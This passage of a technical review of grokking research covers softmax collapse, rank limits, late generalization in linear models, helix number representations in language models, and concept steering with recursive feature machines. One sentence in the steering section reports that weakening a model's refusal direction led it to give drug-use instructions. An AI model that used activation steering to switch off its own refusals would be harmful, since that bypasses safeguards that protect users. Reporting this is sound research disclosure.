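The computer rounds the denominator to 1, so the probability is 1 and the loss is exactly zero. The gradient for the correct answer's logit is the probability minus 1, so it is also zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. With 53 significant bits, the same lead would still leave a small gradient, and collapse would begin only at a lead of about 41.

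The logits grow this large because, once all training answers are correct, multiplying every logit by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss without changing any answer. In a ReLU network with L layers and no constant terms, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logits by c^L. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization, the weight updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9.

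They then trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and counted the collapsed examples. When the training set was large enough, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when collapse set in. Collapse happened later at higher numerical precision. When the networks trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all. Deliberately setting the gradients for the correct answers to zero stopped generalization in a very similar way.

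Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential eˣ in softmax with

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0.

For logits of 25 and 0, the exponentials are about 72 billion and 1, while s gives 26 and 1, which the computer can add without rounding away the smaller number. With s in place of the exponential, a network with two hidden layers trained on 40% of the table grokked without weight decay, even as its norm increased substantially.

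The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that only rescales the weights w:

g⊥ = g − ((w·g)/(w·w)) w.

A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no period of memorization first. With plain gradient descent, each step is perpendicular to the weights, so the squared norm changes from ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + η²‖g⊥‖². The norm can never fall, so this network can't have generalized by shrinking its weights.

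On this account, weight decay helps because it shrinks the weights along the direction in which they would otherwise grow. At first, increasing the logits lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty. Once the two effects balance, only changes in other directions can lower the sum of loss and penalty, and the network begins to generalize.

The delay also depends on how easily a network can memorize. Prieto and colleagues replaced the one-hot codes with random 14-digit binary codes, which make memorization harder. Training and test accuracy then rose together without weight decay.

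Softmax collapse can't occur with squared loss, which doesn't use softmax and increases when outputs overshoot their targets. This helps explain why Gromov's networks could grok without weight decay. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer didn't generalize without it, even with squared loss, so rounding errors in softmax are only one obstacle to generalization.

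### Whether simpler weights cause generalization

If weight decay favors simpler solutions, forcing a network to be simple might make it generalize sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this using the effective rank of the weight matrices, a count of directions in which weak ones count less.

In their transformers, the rank of the MLP's input weights fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether that took 6,500 steps or 21,000. All of these networks had fitted their training data within 250 steps, so the fall is tied to generalization, not memorization. After step 4,000, the effective rank of these weights fell by 60% in networks that grokked, but by only 15% to 23% in those that never did. The fall usually began while test accuracy was rising, so the timing alone doesn't rule out that it helped the networks generalize.

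*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports a much longer lag, about 20,000 steps, between generalization and compression. A rank measured when test accuracy jumps is therefore temporary and does not describe the finished network.

For a direct test, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of a matrix W by writing it as a product AB with a narrow middle dimension. Since this form changes training even when it sets no limit, they also trained control networks with a product of full rank. The results for the MLP's input weights, with five networks per row, were:

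| Form of the matrix | Networks that grokked | Average steps to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 10,500 |
| Product, full rank | 5 | 14,100 |
| Product, rank at most 32 | 5 | 14,350 |
| Product, rank at most 24 | 4 | 16,312 |
| Product, rank at most 16 | 3 | 16,417 |

The finished circuit needs only about 13 directions in this matrix, so all three limits are high enough to allow it, yet none made the networks generalize sooner. Limiting the embedding did more harm, and 15 of 20 networks failed to grok. Low rank is evidently a consequence of the transition in these networks.

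In networks with one hidden layer and no attention, writing the first matrix as a full-rank product cut the time to generalize from about 12,480 steps to 1,670. Limiting the product's rank to 32 raised it to 4,130. The rank limit therefore slowed generalization, but without the full-rank control, comparing the limited network with an ordinary one would have suggested that low rank speeds up grokking.

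### Depth, activation functions and the task

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) varied the design of networks trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Grokking occurred in four of five networks with two layers, none of five with four layers, and three of five with eight layers. The eight-layer networks were wider and had residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need such stabilizing features to grok.

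Their own results for activation functions weaken this conclusion. They trained one set of four-layer networks at the same settings as before, and another with a quarter of the weight decay, three times the learning rate and twice the width. No network with GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU, grokked in the first set, but all five did in the second, with an average delay of 45,600 steps. Two of the five ReLU networks grokked in the first set, and all five did in the second, with an average delay of 196,800 steps. Four-layer networks can therefore grok without residual connections. Because three settings changed at once, we can't tell which mattered most, though Manir and Rupa attribute the GELU failures to weight decay that was too strong for the networks to memorize.

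Transformers and attention-free networks had similar average delays (50,800 and 45,600 steps) when each had settings that suited it, though the transformers' delays varied about four times as much.

Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, kept the training settings fixed and changed the task. The networks were trained on addition tables of about 100 cells, in which a number's label as the first input could differ from its label as the second. When the labels agreed, networks of 12,000, one million and 50 million weights all grokked. When the two labelings were four swaps apart, 7 of 12 networks with 12,000 weights grokked, compared with 2 of 12 with one million and none with 50 million. Lower learning rates and longer training hardly helped the largest networks.

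Learning rate and weight decay were the same for both labelings, so their product can't explain the difference. A formula based on norms could still fit if the harder task changed the norms, but Ootani didn't test this. Ootani also notes that changing only the computer's floating-point environment reversed the outcome for 16% to 19% of random seeds, so comparisons based on a few runs are unreliable.

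Other researchers have shortened the delay without settling its cause. Lee and colleagues (2024) amplified the components of the gradient that change slowly during training. Manir and Rupa put the resulting speedup at more than 50-fold. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) found that regulating each neuron's activity gave the most consistent benefit on sparse parity and on a classification task with some wrong labels. Removing connections was the second most helpful change.

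### Which explanations compete

Leon suggests that the existing accounts may describe different aspects of the same process, which is plausible for a transformer trained with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. Its random starting features can fit the training data only with large weights, and the features it learns later give the same logits with smaller ones. Circuit efficiency explains why weight decay favors the second solution, the norm formula estimates how long weight decay takes to reach it, and the lazy-to-rich account describes how the features change during that time. The fall in rank is a later result of the same change.

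The accounts conflict when taken as general explanations of grokking. Networks have grokked while their weight norms rose, so grokking can't require the weights to shrink. The effect of output scale also favors lazy training over weight size as the reason large starting weights delay generalization.

Varma and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues also disagree about the role of weight decay. Varma and colleagues argue that it selects the circuit that needs smaller weights, while Prieto and colleagues argue that it mainly stops the logits from growing so that learning can continue. Ungrokking supports the selection view, because rounding errors don't explain why a network would give up a circuit that already works. However, StableMax shows that a network can reach the general solution without weight decay. The two results are compatible if gradient descent can find that solution by itself,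 and weight decay speeds up the change and determines which circuit survives when both fit the data.

Repeating the ungrokking runs with StableMax and no weight decay could test this. If weight decay causes the return to memorization, test accuracy should stay high even on a very small training set. If accuracy collapses, something in gradient descent itself must push the network toward the more efficient circuit, as Varma and colleagues suspect.

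## Delayed generalization without feature learning

The explanations of the delay so far concern networks whose features can change, but linear models with fixed features also grok. Ridge regression is the clearest case. It fits f(x) = θ·φ(x) by minimizing the squared error plus a weight decay penalty on θ, where φ(x) is a fixed list of features.

### Two weights and one training example

Take the model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and let the correct answer be x₁. The only training example is x = (1, 0) with the answer 1. With the loss ½(θ₁ − 1)², learning rate η and weight decay λ, one step of gradient descent is

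θ₁ ← θ₁ − η(θ₁ − 1) − ηλθ₁

θ₂ ← (1 − ηλ)θ₂.

The example determines θ₁, which approaches 1/(1 + λ). It contains no information about θ₂, because x₂ is zero, so only weight decay changes that weight. Suppose η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, and the weights start at θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. Each step multiplies the distance of θ₁ from its final value by 0.8999, but multiplies θ₂ by 0.9999. If the test inputs have entries of 1 or −1 at random, the average squared test error is (θ₁ − 1)² + θ₂²:

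| Step | θ₁ | θ₂ | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 22 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.0098 | 1.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.000001 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.368 | 0.000001 | 0.14 |
| 23,026 | 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

The training error falls below 0.01 after 22 steps. The test error takes about ln(10)/(ηλ) steps, or 23,000, to do the same. Halving λ doubles the number of steps for the test error and leaves the number for the training error unchanged.

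During the delay, weight decay only removes the arbitrary starting value of θ₂. If the correct answer were x₁ + x₂, the starting value θ₂ = 1 would be right, but weight decay would still shrink it to zero because the training data contain no information about the correct value. The test error would fall to about 0.01 by step 22 and then climb towards 1.

### The theorem for ridge regression

Xu and colleagues proved the general version for n examples and m features, with m larger than n. The feature vectors of the examples span at most n dimensions. The part of θ inside this span fits the data. In its slowest direction, its distance from its final value is multiplied by 1 − ηs − ηλ at each step, where s is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ. The part outside the span shrinks more slowly, by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step.

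For a training target ε and a test error c that is at least as large, the theorem describes three stages:

1. After step t₁, the training loss stays below ε.
2. Until step t₂, the test loss is still above c.
3. Eventually, the test loss falls below ε and stays there.

The bounds on the two times are

t₁ ≤ ln(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ηs)

t₂ ≥ (1/(4ηλ)) ln[(m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/κ) + ‖θ\*‖)²)].

Here θ₀ is the vector of starting weights, which are random with variance ν², and θ\* is the vector of correct weights. Every feature vector has length at most b, and κ, the counterpart of s for the whole input distribution, is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ. The first bound doesn't depend on λ and the second grows as 1/λ, so a small enough weight decay makes the delay arbitrarily long. The theorem holds with high probability if there are enough examples, m is sufficiently larger than n, and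 λ is small.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 Gaussian features, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. For these values, the bounds put t₁ below roughly 1,500 steps and t₂ above about 12,000. Both times grew logarithmically with the size of the starting weights, t₂ more than t₁. Training on fewer examples sped up fitting and so widened the gap, while the number of features had little effect.

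These experiments are an extreme case of forgetting. The correct answers have an average square of 0.001, and the target for the test loss was 0.01, so a model that always output zero would have met that target from the start.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, pointed out that the delay comes only from directions that appear in new inputs but not in the training data. Weights along directions missing from both shrink just as slowly but don't affect the test loss. In a synthetic linear model, Kim rescaled the weights along the directions that cause the delay without changing any training prediction, and the delay shifted by the predicted logarithmic amount.

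But fixed features don't always produce a delay. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) trained a model on subtraction modulo 97. Its features were fixed waves in the two inputs, always including the one wave that the answer requires, and only the output weights were trained. The model reached 100% test accuracy with 1,089 waves but only 18.5% with 4,225. They found no case in which it memorized first and generalized later. With too many waves, the weights that minimize the penalized loss don't generalize, so further training can't help. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of examples it requires grows with b⁴, which is about 18 million for 4,225 waves, and the whole table has only 9,409 cells. Kam and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 throughout and expect the delay to return as weight decay approaches zero.

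### How an accuracy threshold creates a jump

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a linear model that learns to imitate another linear model. The answers are real numbers, so "accuracy" needs a definition. Levi and colleagues adopted one that Liu and colleagues had used, in which an answer is correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. With Gaussian inputs, the errors have a normal distribution whose variance is the loss L, and therefore

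accuracy = erf(√(ε/(2L))),

where erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For ε = 0.001 this gives:

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 68% |
| 0.00025 | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% |

If the loss falls by a constant factor every thousand steps, accuracy stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply, even though nothing special happens to the model as the loss passes ε.

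For the test accuracy to rise later than the training accuracy, the test loss must also lag behind the training loss. It does so here because a finite sample contains more of some input directions than of others. The model is slow to correct its errors along the weakly represented directions. Those errors count for little in the training loss but fully in the test loss. Let r be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of examples. For r below 1 and no weight decay, both losses eventually fall at about the same rate, 4η(1 − √r)², but the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². It therefore reaches a strict threshold later by about

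ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

steps. With η = 0.01, that is 41 steps for r = 0.1 and 56,000 for r = 0.9. Above r = 1, part of the test loss never disappears without weight decay.

Levi and colleagues call grokking in this model an artifact of how accuracy is defined. That fairly describes the sudden jump in accuracy, but not the lag between training and test performance. At r = 0.9, the test loss is eventually about 380 times the training loss, regardless of the accuracy threshold.

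Plotting the test loss shows whether a threshold in the accuracy metric could fully explain the delay. It could not in Power and colleagues' division run, where the test loss rose for most of the plateau. The flat test loss of recursive feature machines also counted against the simplest version of the mirage argument.

### Learning a feature before it helps

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* analyzes a model in which a useful feature does grow during training. Each input contains one core feature, equal to the label (1 or −1) times a small signal strength ε, and d nuisance features of pure noise. The model is

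f(x) = uvx₁ + w·z,

where x₁ is the core feature and z holds the nuisance features. The product θ = εuv measures how much of the answer comes from the core feature, and it should reach 1.

The nuisance weights w can fit much of the training data almost immediately, because random noise always correlates a little with the training labels. The core coefficient grows slowly, since its gradient is proportional to ε and to its own current size. With n examples, n greater than d, and no weight decay, the time to reach a given test accuracy is approximately

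(1/(2ε(1 − d/n))) ln[((1 − θ₀)/θ₀) z_p √(d/(n − d))],

where θ₀ is the starting value of θ, and z_p is 1.645 for an accuracy of 95%. The formula gives these times, in units of steps multiplied by the learning rate:

| Signal strength ε | d/n | Starting value θ₀ | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 4,250 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 425 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 740 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 3,100 |

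A ten times stronger signal makes the delay ten times shorter, and more examples per dimension also shorten it considerably. A larger starting value shortens it only logarithmically. In ridge regression, larger starting weights lengthened the delay because they were an error that training had to remove, whereas here θ₀ is the beginning of the useful feature. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also reports that adding irrelevant input dimensions can widen the gap between training and test accuracy in models other than neural networks.

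A model can learn the core feature well before it reaches high test accuracy, particularly when d is close to n. With 395 nuisance features and 400 examples, the nuisance weights add so much noise that θ = 0.5 gives a test accuracy of only about 54%. At θ = 0.9 it is about 84%, and reaching 95% requires θ = 0.94. Anyone who tracked only test accuracy would therefore conclude that the model learned the feature much later than it did.

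This model groks without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents it from generalizing. For ε = 0.01 and d/n = 0.9, a weight decay of 0.001 is enough to drive the core coefficient to zero.

### A boundary that moves away and comes back

Linear classifiers can also generalize late. Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinai, in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, showed that logistic regression can overfit for an arbitrarily long time before generalizing when a flat boundary can almost separate the two classes. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found a delay on fully separable data.

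Their classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, and the best boundary has b = 0. All examples influence b early in training, but later only those closest to the boundary (the support vectors) do. If one class has more support vectors, b moves away from zero, to about half the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts. The boundary's distance from its correct position is |b|/‖w‖, so it shrinks only because ‖w‖ keeps growing. But ‖w‖ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

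In a two-dimensional experiment, accuracy on ordinary test points was almost perfect after about 100 epochs. Accuracy on test points concentrated near the boundary fell during training and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. The delay occurs from any starting weights and without weight decay. The number of dimensions and the gap between the classes were the same throughout, so the experiment does not test the effect of signal strength or the ratio of samples to dimensions.

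Vedantam and colleagues say they don't observe grokking in its usual form. When they trained a deep network to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s, b behaved as predicted, but ordinary test accuracy stayed near 100%. This mechanism is therefore a weak candidate for explaining grokking in modular arithmetic, where the network gets most test examples wrong during the plateau.

### Distinguishing late accuracy from late features

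A late rise in test accuracy alone doesn't show that features were learned late, and neither does the length of the delay. Kim's theory treats the features as fixed, yet the delay in networks trained on modular addition followed its predicted scaling with learning rate (η), weight decay (λ) and momentum almost exactly. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derived the same dependence on 1/(ηλ) for networks whose features do change, and they point out that this timing can't distinguish fixed features from changing ones.

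Other measurements can, with some precautions:

- **The tangent kernel.** In ridge regression, the neural tangent kernel is φ(x)·φ(x′) and never changes. In the model with a core feature, it is (u² + v²)x₁x₁′ + z·z′. In the first row of the table of delays, u² + v² grows from 0.2 to about 166 by the time test accuracy reaches 95%. Pracher and colleagues tracked this kernel in a network trained on addition modulo 97, after rescaling it to remove changes in overall size. Its wave pattern strengthened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time. The kernel must change towards the task, since Pracher and colleagues also cite image experiments in which it moved substantially before test accuracy improved.
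- **The AGOP.** A changing AGOP is weaker evidence on its own. In the two-weight example, the gradient is (θ₁, θ₂), so the AGOP changes as θ₂ shrinks. Its cosine similarity to the final AGOP rises from 0.45 at step 22 to 0.88 at step 10,000, although the features are still x₁ and x₂. The change indicates feature learning if the layer's WᵀW or the kernel changes with it, as the kernel does in a recursive feature machine.
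- **Causal ablation.** Removing a suspected feature from copies saved during training shows when the model's answers begin to depend on it. Nanda and colleagues did this with excluded loss. The feature must also be absent or weak in the early copies, because a model can come to rely late on a feature it had from the start.
- **Refitting the output weights.** One can freeze the hidden layers of a copy saved during the plateau and fit new output weights to the same training data. If the refitted model generalizes, the features were already good enough and only the output weights were late. If only later copies pass this test, the features themselves improved.

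Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, for modular addition with one-hot inputs, a fixed kernel that treats all numbers alike needs to train on a constant fraction of all pairs to generalize. High test accuracy after training on a small fraction of the pairs is therefore good evidence that a network learned features at some point, but the accuracy curve doesn't show when they formed.

The absence of a delay doesn't show whether a network learned features either. Tian notes that a network without a late rise in test accuracy may be stuck in lazy training, may have learned good features so early that training and test accuracy rose together, or may have settled on features that don't generalize.

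## What carries over to large models and natural data

Modular addition has two advantages over language for researchers. They know which rule the network should find, and they can train on the same few thousand examples long enough to see the network memorize them well before it generalizes. A large language model is trained on most of its text only about once, and researchers have no list of the features it should learn. A circuit found in modular addition might therefore also appear in a large model without the delay between memorization and generalization, and a method for finding features might work there even if neither the circuit nor the delay appears.

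### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models place numbers on circles, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap around and so gives them no obvious reason to. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion weights, on all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

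In GPT-J, the activations for different numbers contained strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and a part that grew roughly linearly from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a wave of period 100 and modeled the activation for each number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the four periods T. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

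To find out whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a problem such as a′ + b, replaced the activation for a′ with one for a, and measured how much the logit of the answer to a + b rose. In the most responsive layer, the average rises were:

| Replacement for the activation | Rise in the correct logit |
|---|---|
| The actual activation for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
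| The directions of greatest variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix has 86% of the effect of the real activation. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, it had no such effect, so the flexibility of the fitted functions alone doesn't explain the result.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position of the problem. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into logits. For example, in 36 + 59, the two numbers are at 216° and 324° on the circle of period 10, where each step is 36°. Their angles add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle of period 100, each step is only 3.6°, and the sum is at 342°, the position of 95. A small error on this circle could turn 95 into 94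 or 96, but the circle of period 10 separates those answers from 95 by 36°.

This is the Clock's method of adding angles, but these periods suit decimal notation, whereas the frequencies in small transformers vary with the random seed. All four periods divide 100, so 37 and 137 have the same position on every circle. The sums go up to 198, so rotation alone can't determine the answer, and the line or some other signal has to supply the hundreds digit.

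The evidence is also less complete than for the small transformer. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected about 1% of GPT-J's neurons and held the rest at their average values, and the model could still answer 80% of the problems. Replacing the selected neurons' inputs with fitted waves and lines preserved roughly 75% of the performance. They could not isolate the step that multiplies the waves. A helix for a + b shows how the model represents the result but not which method produced it, because the Pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b.

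Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use. The helix for a + b had less effect in Llama 3.1-8B than in the other two models. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix for a did worse than the directions of greatest variation. The study covers only fully trained models, so it doesn't show whether the circles formed gradually or after a period of memorization.

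### Rotation or a lookup table

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a trained substitute whose features are easier to interpret, and followed how those features influence each other. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works like a lookup table on the final digits, 6 and 9, and gives a final digit of 5. If the estimate is off by at most 4, the answer lies between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

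The helix allows the same division of labor. The line and the circle of period 100 give the approximate sum, and the circle of period 10 gives its last digit. A lookup table for final digits and a rotation with period 10 have identical outputs, but the table needs a separate entry for each pair of digits, while the rotation applies one formula to all of them.

The difference in methods may explain part of the disagreement. The substitute layers consist of features that are each active on few inputs, which favors a description in separate cases, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves, which favors a smooth description. They also cite Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who argue that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in individual neurons instead of a single algorithm. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 could be one such heuristic, or it could be responding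 to one position on a circle.

An intervention might distinguish these accounts. Researchers could move a number's activation halfway between 6 and 7 on the circle of period 10 and measure the angle of the sum. A rotation should move the sum by half a step too, whereas a table would probably produce the result for 6, the result for 7, or a mixture of both.

### Looking for grokking in a single pass

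The usual definition of grokking requires a gap between performance on training data and performance on new data. When a model sees each text only once, its training loss on each batch, measured before the weights change, is also its loss on new data, so there is no gap to observe. Performance can still plateau and then jump, as it did in the parity networks of Barak and colleagues. But those networks received new examples at every step, so they had no fixed training set to memorize.

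Researchers can test for memorization by comparing a model's loss on documents it has seen with its loss on similar documents it hasn't. A lower loss on the seen documents indicates memorization. Researchers can then check whether an ability that depends on those documents appears much later.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with seven billion weights. Its layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and only some of them process any given input. They examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints on 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions in each of four domains: math, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

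They count a text as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss stays low and close to its final value. They measure generalization by briefly fine-tuning each checkpoint to follow instructions and then testing it on benchmarks. They group the texts by when the model memorized them and the test questions by when it began to get them consistently right, then match groups of texts to groups of questions with similar content.

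Li and colleagues show four matched pairs from the math domain. In these pairs, test accuracy rose well after the training loss had leveled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later. They call this local grokking because different groups go through it at different times. Across whole domains, the model had to memorize many more texts before benchmark results improved in math and code than in common sense and specialist knowledge.

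The grouping creates part of this pattern. Suppose the model learns to answer 1,000 questions at times spread evenly over training. Overall accuracy then rises in a straight line, but accuracy jumps suddenly within each group of questions learned at about the same time. The jumps are therefore not evidence of grokking. The order of events is more informative, but it may also be biased, because the study focuses on texts memorized early, which leave more time for later improvement.

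"Memorized" also has an unusual meaning here. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the loss on a text can become low before the model has trained on it, because the model combines what it learned from other texts. That is generalization by the ordinary definition. The delay would then be between predicting text well and answering questions about related subjects, which are different tasks, whereas the training and test examples in the modular addition experiments belong to the same task.

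Li and colleagues also tracked the path of experts that each text takes through the layers. After the loss had leveled off, the paths of different texts became more similar, and the experts chosen in neighboring layers became more consistent. Unlike restricted loss, these two measures don't require knowledge of the finished circuit. Both correlated strongly with benchmark results, but many quantities rise or fall steadily during pretraining, and any two will correlate over ten checkpoints. A stronger test would be whether the paths predict which group of questions improves next.

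### Concept directions from the AGOP

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) has a more practical use in language models. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) used recursive feature machines (RFMs) to find directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as toxicity or hallucination (false statements presented as fact).

They start with prompts labeled 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and record each layer's activation at the last token. For every layer, an RFM learns to predict the label from the activation, and the top eigenvector of its AGOP is that layer's concept vector. To detect the concept in a new text, they project the activations onto these vectors and give the results from all layers to a second predictor. To steer the model towards the concept, they add a multiple of each layer's vector to that layer's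 activations while the model writes.

This method uses the AGOP of the RFM, not of the language model, so its success doesn't test whether the neural feature ansatz holds in language models or whether the AGOP explains how they learn.

A linear probe is the natural comparison. It predicts the label with f(x) = β·x, so its AGOP is ββᵀ and the top eigenvector is simply the direction of β. An RFM can improve on this only if the label depends on the activations in a nonlinear way, or if its reweighting helps it ignore irrelevant directions. On four tests of detecting hallucinations with Llama 3.1-8B, the accuracies in percent were:

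| Method | HaluEval | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, best layer | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 | 67.9 |
| RFM, all layers | 93.8 | 83.7 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9 | 84.0 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5 | 81.8 | 61.4 | 66.7 |

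The second column tests directions learned from question answering on more general text, and the last tests predictions of which of six kinds of hallucination a user's query is likely to cause. With all layers combined, the RFM's score minus linear regression's ranges from −0.3 to 2.3 points. The reported uncertainties are around four points on FAVA and six on HaluEval-Wild, so most of these differences mean little. The RFM's clearest advantage is on general text with a single layer, where it beats linear regression by 3.4 points and logistic regression by 11. Combining layers reduces that advantage and puts linear regression slightly ahead.

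Beaglehole and colleagues report that their steering method worked on some concepts for which earlier methods, based on contrasting pairs of prompts, failed. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, a later version of the work, published in *Science* in February 2026, covers 512 concepts, from fears and moods to locations. Finding and applying a direction took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples. Newer and larger models were easier to steer, but the team could not test closed models such as Claude. Weakening the concept of refusal also led a model to give instructions for using cocaine.

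These effects show that the directions influence the output, but not that an RFM is needed to find them. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) extracts concept vectors with five methods, including the difference between average activations, linear regression and RFMs. Each method yields a direction that can be added to the activations in the same way.

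A direction can also predict a concept from features that only correlate with it. The lipstick detector relied mainly on the eyes, and a hallucination probe might rely on the length or style of an answer. Good accuracy on the same benchmark wouldn't reveal this, so tests on different kinds of text matter more than slightly higher accuracy on familiar text.

### A kernel method that worked on arithmetic

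Another attempt to carry a method over from modular addition used the empirical neural tangent kernel, which is computed from a network's gradients at the end of training instead of at the start. *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* explains that a linear approximation based on this kernel may describe a trained network well even if training was far from lazy. Researchers have confirmed this in some cases but don't know in general when it holds.

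If it does hold, the kernel's strongest eigenvectors might reveal the network's features. Lin (2025) tested this in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, using a network with one hidden layer trained on modular addition. The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the strongest few groups, and the eigenvectors above the drop matched the Fourier features. Some directions also appeared interpretable in a language model with 270 million weights.

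In *Progress Report* (November 2026), Lin gave the method lower priority as a way to find features. Lin used mean-field theory, which describes the average behavior of many neurons, to study whether the arithmetic result is a special case or whether a gap in the eigenvalues and a rotation of the eigenvectors towards the learned features should be expected more generally.

The symmetry of modular addition gives a separate reason to doubt that a kernel's eigenvectors should match useful features in models trained on text. If shifting all the numbers around the circle by the same amount leaves a kernel's values unchanged, its eigenvectors include waves, just as they do for circulant matrices. A network that has learned to add treats all numbers roughly alike, so its kernel approximately has this symmetry. Text has no comparable symmetry that would make the eigenvectors match useful features.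 It also has no known correct features to compare them with, so someone has to judge whether a direction looks meaningful.

### Thirty-two weights, or most neurons

Researchers disagree widely about how much of a network they understand, partly because they use different standards. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, uses a very strict one. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of ARC's small networks, which have 8 to 1,408 weights and are trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32 weights. ARC does not fully understand the next one it studied in depth, which has 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons and takes lists of ten numbers.

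ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, without averaging over test examples. With ten possible answers, a very crude estimate before any analysis would be 10%. ARC then adds up, in bits, how much remains surprising given the explanation. For instance, if the measured accuracy would still be a one-in-1,024 coincidence, that leaves 10 bits. Surprising results inside the calculation also count toward the total. ARC considers the network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it.

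Such a standard is hard to meet. The proof by Yip and colleagues for modular addition guarantees much less than the network achieves. For the network with 432 weights, Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation.

ARC has since beaten random sampling on one class of much larger networks, wide MLPs with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method that estimates the average output of such a network without running it. But because their weights are random, these networks contain no learned features. Hilton compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder.

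Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) is far more optimistic about large models. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

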